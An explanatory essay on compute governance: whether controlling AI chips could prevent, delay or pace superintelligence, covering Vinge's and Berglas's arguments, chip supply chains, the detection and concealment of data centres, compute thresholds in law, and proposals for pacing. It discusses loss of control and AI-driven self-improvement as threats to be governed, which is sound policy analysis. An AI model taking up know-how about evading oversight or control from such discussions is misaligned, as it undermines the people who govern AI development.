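# Can a superintelligent singularity be prevented by controlling computing hardware?

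## What would it mean to prevent a singularity by controlling computers?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines exceed human intelligence and then drive progress faster than people can follow. Some people who think it would be dangerous propose to prevent or delay it by controlling hardware. Companies train today's most capable AI on tens of thousands of specialised chips at a time, so whoever controls the chips might also control what anybody can build with them. Specialists call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means computing power as a quantity that officials could measure and ration.

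The underlying idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He was in favour of building one early and wrote that human survival depends on it.

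The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for what would follow. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print, but people cite his 1993 talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, *Technological Singularity*. In it, he compared the change to the rise of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can imagine the results of an action before trying it and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds above the human level would bring a similar speed-up, and the old models for predicting human affairs would stop working.

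Many writers now use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably, as the philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity*, but it helps to keep them apart here. The explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round making the next one faster. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which AI is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. People might reach that level slowly, through ordinary research, without an explosion. The loop is no longer purely a thought experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

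### How computing power turns into AI

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's computers find good values for the parameters by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting every parameter slightly. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it took.

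A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition as the model reads a fragment, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text therefore takes a hundred times as much computation to train.

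AI chips are processors that do this arithmetic in parallel on a massive scale. The standard chip for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 at about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware. Since companies use many kinds of chip, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

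Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but large runs typically get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single chip would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 chips would need a little under five months. Developers disclose less than they used to, so there may well be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

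Developers spend so much on computing because more parameters let a model capture more patterns, more examples give it more patterns to capture, and more chips let researchers try more ideas. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1998) reported that AI tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster machines. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total factor of roughly 10,000, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance.

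That record doesn't show how much the chips contributed, because training methods also improved over the same years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by people who want strict limits, argues against relying on chip controls alone. It notes that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other.

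### Vinge's argument that a ban is futile

Vinge took up the question of prevention directly, in a passage under the heading "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?" He tied the arrival of superhuman machines to hardware, and then argued that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid them. His premises, separated out, are these:

1. Minds don't have to be biological. Vinge noted the objections of Roger Penrose and John Searle, but reported general agreement on this point at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine.
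2. A machine as intelligent as a person probably needs hardware about as powerful as a brain. He allowed that weaker hardware might support a very slow mind, and thought this far-fetched.
3. Hardware will reach that level. Progress had followed a steady curve for decades, and most people at the workshop put parity with the brain ten to forty years away.
4. Software will follow. Writing it would involve many false starts, so he expected success only once hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
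5. Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
6. The advantage is so compelling that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Forbidding the technology only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

The first four premises support the forecast, but Vinge acknowledged that it could fail. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress might then level off before computers matched the brain, because engineers couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvement. There would be some very powerful computers but no runaway. Vinge therefore counted a stall in hardware among the things that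 would prevent a singularity. He described a stall that engineers might run into, and didn't consider governments causing one on purpose.

The argument against a ban depends on the sixth premise, which has a gap. If every government fears the technology and forbids it, the "somebody else" who gets it first must be a government that cheats or a private group that hides. Even if every actor wants a superhuman machine, a cheating government or hidden group may not be able to build one. That depends on what the machine takes to build. Secret work is easy when it needs a few programmers and ordinary computers, and much harder when it needs a building full of rare chips and as much electricity as a city. Vinge also assumed that actors would still have an incentive to race even if they feared losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question that assumption.

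He dismissed safer designs because of the same competitive pressure. He thought that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. But he granted at the end of the passage that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

### Berglas's proposal to starve AI of processing power

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas was at least as alarmed as Vinge but came to the opposite practical conclusion. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, which he was still revising in 2012, agreed that nobody can outlaw the software. He thought that would be like trying to stop the spread of knowledge, and that as the field got close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish the work. He instead proposed a moratorium on faster computers,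 writing "Just make it illegal to build the chips", because chips can't be made in a garage. Making them takes large investments, ultra-pure silicon, very precise machinery and big teams from many specialities.

Berglas's precedent was nuclear fuel. A bomb is relatively easy to make once one has plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but these materials are very hard to produce, and governments control them. Computing also depends on a physical ingredient that few can make, but computers were already in everyday use, whereas hardly anyone needs plutonium at home. Berglas replied by imagining a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium. Nobody would accept plutonium scattered throughout society for the sake of cheap driving, and he thought people would feel the same about fast computers once they understood the danger.

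A freeze was the minimum. Ideally, he wrote, the world would destroy existing processors and make new ones weaker. He suggested that a machine with a 10-megahertz processor and one megabyte of memory, about what a desktop computer had in 1990, would still run almost every useful application except games with elaborate graphics.

Berglas went that far partly because he conceded that existing hardware might already be enough, particularly if somebody linked many processors into a supercomputer or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). He roughly estimated that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop of the time should match the whole brain, because those desktops understood speech almost as well as people do, and people seem to use well over 0.01% of the brain's volume for it. He also conceded that hardware was rarely what held AI back, because "we simply do not know how to write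 the software". He thought the missing software might be small, since he calculated that the genetic difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans could be as little as 0.01 megabytes. This suggested to him that a few insights might solve the problem quite suddenly.

These concessions weaken the case for a simple freeze. If existing machines are nearly sufficient and only an idea is missing, then halting chip progress would leave enough hardware in place to run the idea once someone has it. This danger is now called a hardware overhang, a stock of existing hardware that better software could suddenly put to much greater use. Events since 2012 support his proposal more than his diagnosis, because the advances that followed used enormously more hardware, and nobody could have carried out a run like Grok 4's on the chips of 2008. We can't tell from history whether other methods would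 have made the same advances with less hardware.

Controlling hardware would also have an economic cost. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that cites Berglas for an early informal version of the idea, points out that regulating chip progress would probably set a minimum price for processing power and so make cheap uses, such as the small processors inside other products, more expensive.

Proposals to limit hardware differ widely on where the limit should lie. Cogliati (2025) would shut down advanced chip fabrication and return consumers to machines with 512 kilobytes of memory and ten million operations a second. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests, on its page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, that no individual should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. The second limit allows some 800 million times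 as much raw speed. Nobody knows how little hardware a dangerous AI would need, so the website recommends erring on the low side, reasoning that it is better to hamper a few people's projects than to kill everyone.

### Prevention, delay and pacing

Vinge asked whether anyone could prevent the singularity. Berglas made the much more modest claim that his plan might delay disaster by "a few decades or centuries" and give researchers more time to work on friendly AI. People who argue about controlling computers often don't distinguish between aims like these, but a policy that fails to prevent a singularity can still delay it.

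Permanent prevention is an extreme standard because it means that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A single breach anywhere would end it, and its supporters could never declare success. Under Vinge's broad definition, controlling computers couldn't fully achieve this even in principle, since one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was biological improvement of the human brain. Hardly any current proposal asks for this much. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence that would lift once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The draft treaty mentioned above also asks for less than permanent prevention, as the word "premature" in its title indicates.

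Delay means superintelligence arrives years or decades later than it otherwise would. Success is a matter of degree, since a limit that fails after fifteen years still provides fifteen years of delay. The value of that time depends on how people use it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that stopping the production of new AI chips could be enough to delay dangerous AI by decades.

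However, a pause in research can delay progress by much less than the length of the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops work while its compute keeps growing. Suppose, for example, that compute doubles every year, so that after *t* years the research done adds up to 2^*t* − 1 units. Without a pause, the laboratory reaches 15 units at the end of year four. If it stops for all of year two, it forgoes 2 units, but its larger compute lets it make them up quickly, and it reaches 15 units after about 4.17 years, a delay of two months. This is the best argument for controlling chip production as well as training, because if the stock of chips stops growing, the laboratory has much less additional compute to catch up with after a pause.

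Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei proposed it in September 2026, saying explicitly that training would continue while companies took enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators checked that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing can succeed completely if safety work keeps up, even if superintelligence still arrives. Amodei, its best-known advocate, rejects the stronger aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He has a commercial interest in that position, but he also gives reasons for it, chiefly the risk that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and his belief that AI can be built safely.

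### What a hardware strategy depends on

Any plan to achieve one of these aims by controlling computers depends on four linked claims. How strictly each claim must hold varies with the aim.

1. **Large compute is necessary.** If a clever program on a few ordinary machines could become superintelligent, control of big data centres would miss it. The link between compute and ability so far is strong evidence about the present way of building AI. It says little about methods that nobody has invented yet.

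2. **Somebody can find the compute.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a compute threshold, a set number of operations beyond which a rule applies. Such a rule means nothing unless inspectors know where the chips are and can tell roughly what their owners are doing with them.

3. **Large compute stays necessary.** Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less hardware. Even supporters of strict limits expect this: the companion website says that the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever", and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* would leave consumer computers alone only as long as dangerous AI can't be made with very little compute. Permanent prevention needs this link to hold for good, whereas a ten-year delay needs it for ten years.

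4. **Everyone who matters complies.** For pacing, that may mean a handful of leading companies and the governments over them. For prevention it means every actor capable of building a superintelligence, anywhere on Earth, and how many of those there are depends on the previous link. While a dangerous training run takes a hundred thousand chips, the list is short enough to negotiate with. If the requirement ever fell to a single rack of them, the list would take in most universities and a good many private individuals.

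## Why is hardware the easiest part of AI to control?

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make an AI model, and skilled people to combine them. A government that wanted to control AI could try to ration any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for choosing the hardware. Its nineteen authors include OpenAI staff and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper gives four reasons. Outsiders can detect large amounts of AI hardware, whoever holds it can keep others from using it, officials can measure it, and only a few companies can make it. The paper claims only that hardware is easier to control than the alternatives, so it could still be quite hard to control.

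### The four properties

AI hardware is easier to detect than an algorithm, which fits in a text file, because training a leading model takes a very large cluster. The building that houses the cluster can cover several football fields, and it needs permits, heavy cooling and a large grid connection.

Hardware is excludable, which means that its holder can keep other people from using it. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and capacity that one person is using isn't available to anyone else. Even a hacker who steals computing time loses it once the owner notices. Companies can keep data and algorithms secret for a while, but after publication anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

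Hardware can also be measured. An official can count chips and look up their speed, their memory and how fast they exchange data, and then calculate the most training a cluster could do in a given time. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts favour older researchers and certain fields, and government rationing of researchers would conflict with freedom of thought and association.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three, because it is easier to keep track of chips when they all come from a few factories. The paper rates each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four:

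| | Hardware | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to see how anyone could put another input ahead of hardware.

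The last column shows why the authors want governments to act before training ends. Very few companies can produce a leading model, but the finished model is a file that the company may publish or thieves may steal. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands for training, so finding every copy would then be extremely difficult. Serving a model to millions of people still takes big data centres, so controlling hardware can limit how many people use a model at once, but it can't reliably stop everyone from using it.

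The chips used to train AI are physical objects that people can count, and making them takes an infrastructure at least as complex as the one nuclear weapons needed. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is digital, whereas nuclear weapons needed a complex infrastructure and were physical objects that the other side could count. That is a good argument about finished models, but it doesn't work against control of training, which requires the chips.

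### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Chipmakers print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. One such machine weighs about 165 tons. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make processors. It makes nearly all the world's AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan had about 90% of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025, South Korea 6% and the United States 3%, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms. These are rounded estimates. TSMC also had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, so its position seems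 stable.

The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and processor in a single package.

The companies whose names appear on the chips mostly only design them. Design alone takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, and firms like Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by the five largest designers, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

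A company with a large market share can't always stop production by refusing to take part. If Nvidia stopped selling, the world would lose most of its new capacity for a while, but rival designers could take over Nvidia's slots at TSMC. If one memory maker withdrew, two others would remain. But if TSMC refused to make AI chips, nearly all production outside China would stop, because no other manufacturer could take on more than a small part of the orders. A refusal by ASML would take effect more slowly, because chipmakers could keep producing with the machines they already have, though they would struggle to expand or move to better chips.

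The current shortage suggests that replacement hardware would take a long time to build. Even companies with budgets of many billions have had to wait months or years for large orders, and memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. If the richest companies can't get more supply by paying for it, a secret programme starting from nothing is unlikely to build its own within a few years.

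Hardware may become harder to control over time. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, gets its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Relying on this chain puts it at a large disadvantage, particularly in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware control practicable is getting shorter. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany are a different case because they spread production over more countries but leave it with the same company.

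### What a large training run looks like from outside

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on H100 chips using 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.
- Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips.

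At the H100's launch price, the chips alone would cost about $1.1 billion.

They would also use a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Nvidia specification that Sastry and colleagues cite, so 4,000 servers would draw about 41 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI, for a total of between 50 and 60 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates 300 megawatts with 250,000 households, so this training run would use as much power as 40,000 to 50,000 homes. The developer could use a smaller site and train for longer, but this soon becomes impractical, as the run would take about eight years with 1,000 chips.

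A project like this leaves traces at every stage: a billion-dollar order from a supplier with a waiting list, a building permit, a grid connection, and rows of cooling equipment visible to satellites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much outsiders can learn from such traces about a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, whose first building draws about 42 megawatts, almost exactly what the servers in the example would need. The analysts concluded that the building was running by June 2025 because it was structurally complete and a satellite image showed coloured motion artefacts on some cooling fans. A later image showed water vapour above the cooling towers. By August 2026 they put the whole site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

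The company was not trying to hide its work at Horinger, though. The work began with an official ceremony, and the analysts also used the company's own disclosures. A more secretive developer could build underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that hiding a data centre underground would make it significantly more expensive. Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are computing, because satellite images of fans can't show that.

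A training run of fixed size also gets easier to hide every year. Leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year, so five more years of that would cut the power needed for 10²⁶ operations by about four-fifths, even without better algorithms. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give a partial answer in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. They argue that as long as bigger runs keep producing better models, the most capable models will probably come from a small number of developers with very large clusters. That is enough if only the leading models of the day matter, but it doesn't help if some fixed level of ability is dangerous, because the amount of hardware needed to reach that level keeps shrinking.

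### How much hardware there is, and who has it

No known model had used 10²⁶ operations when the US government made that number a reporting threshold in October 2023. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold, and the institute projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Compute for the very largest models has grown less regularly. Each new GPT model from OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI trained it with less.

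Developers now have the hardware for runs much larger than Grok 4's. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre by computing capacity, has somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed in the example, it could do 10²⁶ operations in under three days, and in ninety days it could do about seven times as many operations as Grok 4's run took.

The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*. Capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold in a year, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate the total would be close to 40 million by December 2026. Such growth also means that about 60% of the world's AI hardware is less than a year old. That helps anyone who wants to put tracking devices or usage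 limits into new chips, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. However, each year of delay adds more hardware than all previous years combined.

Individual sites have grown even faster than the total, and the largest are easy to find without sophisticated detection methods. The record for a single data centre rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, was the largest by electrical power in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average.

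Ownership of AI hardware is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use because they rent it from cloud companies. A government could therefore regulate the cloud companies as well as the developers. Cloud companies already track how many chips each customer rents so that they can bill for them.

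About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a similar split in 2025, with the United States holding 75% of the performance of the clusters it covered and China 15%. It also found that companies' share had grown while that of governments and universities had shrunk.

These figures are very favourable for pacing, since one government and five large owners could cover most of the world's AI hardware. The remaining hardware matters much more for prevention. If 28% of the March 2026 stock is outside the United States, that is more than five million H100-equivalents, enough for some 170 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations.

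The figures are also too rough to show whether somebody is hiding chips. The 32,000 chips in the example are about one in 600 of the world's stock, while most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips, and in September 2026 the public map of data centres covered only 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Governments could do better because they can demand records that independent researchers never see. But they would need to trace individual chips, because subtracting the chips at known sites from total sales would never reveal a missing 32,000.

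### Telling AI chips from the rest

An older doubt about controlling hardware is that the same machine can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or render a film, so a rule against powerful computers would restrict many people who are doing nothing dangerous. Berglas accepted this drawback. Most people who have worked on the problem since then want to avoid it, so they need a rule that separates AI chips from other hardware, and large-scale AI work from all other uses.

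The first separation has become easier because AI chips are now a distinct product. They combine very high speed with fast memory and fast links to thousands of other chips, a combination few people need at home. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from controls, and they use "AI chips" to mean only high-end data-centre chips for AI.

It is harder to distinguish AI from other uses of computing. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so a large building that uses a lot of electricity may have nothing to do with AI. Even heavy, continuous computing isn't proof. As Ansari points out, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and nobody has published an estimate of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. AI chips also do plenty of harmless work.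 Google and Meta, for example, use theirs partly to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

This creates a trade-off along the supply chain. ASML and TSMC have the most power to stop production, but TSMC also makes processors for smartphones, and the memory companies supply phones, cars and game consoles. A general cut in their output would do enormous damage outside AI. A rule on finished AI chips, or on large clusters of them, would do much less damage but would involve many more companies and places.

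No rule of this kind works for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. By the arithmetic above, 32 H100s could train it in ninety days. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover all the harmless ones, so Heim and colleagues recommend controlling compute only for risks that come from a small number of very large models.

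Even for large models, it is hard to know where to set the threshold. The US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, required reports on clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. The 32,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, less than a third of that limit. Yet in three months they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the order's separate threshold for reporting a model.

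## What limits on computing have been proposed?

Under the 2023 executive order, a company that crossed either compute threshold had to report to the government but could keep building. The compute thresholds now in law work similarly. Officials use the number of training operations to decide which developers have extra duties, and a developer that fulfils them can train as large a model as it can afford. Apart from export controls, which restrict who can buy chips, binding limits on computing exist only as proposals. The milder proposals would slow companies down without taking away any chips. The strictest is a treaty that would ban any training run using more than one five-hundredth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

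### Laws that use compute as a trigger

Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because much smaller models can be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

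The European Union's AI Act has a lower general threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The Commission can also make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but the Act doesn't limit how much computing a developer may use to train one.

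California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

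None of these laws limits how much computing a developer may use. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 H100s for ninety days, and a company that filed the required documents could legally use ten or a hundred times as many chips. Legislators use compute as the trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. That makes it convenient even for people who don't want to limit computing.

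In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring a qualified outside body to test every model above a compute threshold, much as aircraft are tested. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei added that more aggressive rules might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

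### Amodei's pacing plan and the SAFE AI Act

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan addresses hardware mainly through export controls, which Amodei wants the United States to keep while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

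In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and again at release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both a release and internal training.
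- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one.
- Above certain levels of capability, companies couldn't train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

None of the five principles limits how much computing a company may use. The waiting period restricts what a company may do with one particular model, but the company can still use its chips to serve customers, run safety tests, or continue capabilities research with older models. The last principle could stop a training run, but whether it did would depend on what the model can do. A company could use any number of chips as long as its safety work kept up.

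Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working during a wait without the newest model's help.

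Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November 2026 until at least January. This temporarily holds back a large use of computing. However, Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and a company that keeps adding hardware can later make up much of a six-week delay.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government broader power over the pace of AI development. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published the bill as a discussion draft in December 2026. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead set bounds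 on the inputs to developing frontier models. Computing power is the input officials can count most easily, so this clause could become the legal basis for a compute cap. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The draft would let the regulator decide whether to impose limits and how large they should be. A cautious regulator could use this power to slow the whole industry. Emergency powers to halt dangerous models would start almost immediately, but most measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay for this field. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028.

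### Rationing computing inside companies

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively proposes ways for regulators to control computing power. Under one proposal, a company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

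For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the rule would allot 700,000 to customers, 250,000 to safety and 50,000 to capabilities. The company could keep all its chips and go on earning money from most of them, so the rule would cost it much less than a shutdown.

A company could get around the limit by buying training data that a customer had generated with the company's models, or by training on its own records of what customers did. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check that the computing served outside customers.

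Safety research needs a different safeguard because it overlaps so much with capabilities research that a regulator would struggle to separate them. The group would make companies publish their safety work, so a company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would bear the full expense and share the benefit with every competitor. However, a company that has to publish everything may avoid using its best methods in safety experiments. The group would allow some exceptions, start the safety requirement at about 5%, and raise it only once the arrangement seemed to work. It calculates that the published safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing would, making the effective allowance nearer 10%.

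If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, the rule would become a temporary pause on frontier training, because any computing that customers didn't use would have to sit idle. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap that needs little preparation. Even then, companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their human researchers could keep making inference more efficient.

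A limit set as a share of a company's hardware doesn't fix the amount of computing it allows. If the company's stock of hardware grew as fast as the world's has lately, its 5% allowance would equal its entire original stock after a little over three years. The proposal includes regular measurements of AI capability so that regulators can adjust the share, but they would have to keep cutting it, against the wishes of some very rich companies, just to hold the allowance steady.

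The group is more worried about timing. A constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when moving quickly is riskier and models are good enough to help with safety research. Under one alternative, companies could use for AI research only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would allow faster progress than the rule on shares when models are less capable, and slower progress when they are more capable. It is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period, and it also limits how companies use models without limiting their hardware.

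Ideally, the group would replace limits on computing with a direct limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by several outside assessors. Companies could then move faster whenever they had good evidence that it was safe. But someone would have to be able to estimate that probability, and the group admits that companies would press the assessors for low numbers. Auditors can check a percentage of computing far more easily, which is a good reason to start with that even if it is a poor measure of danger.

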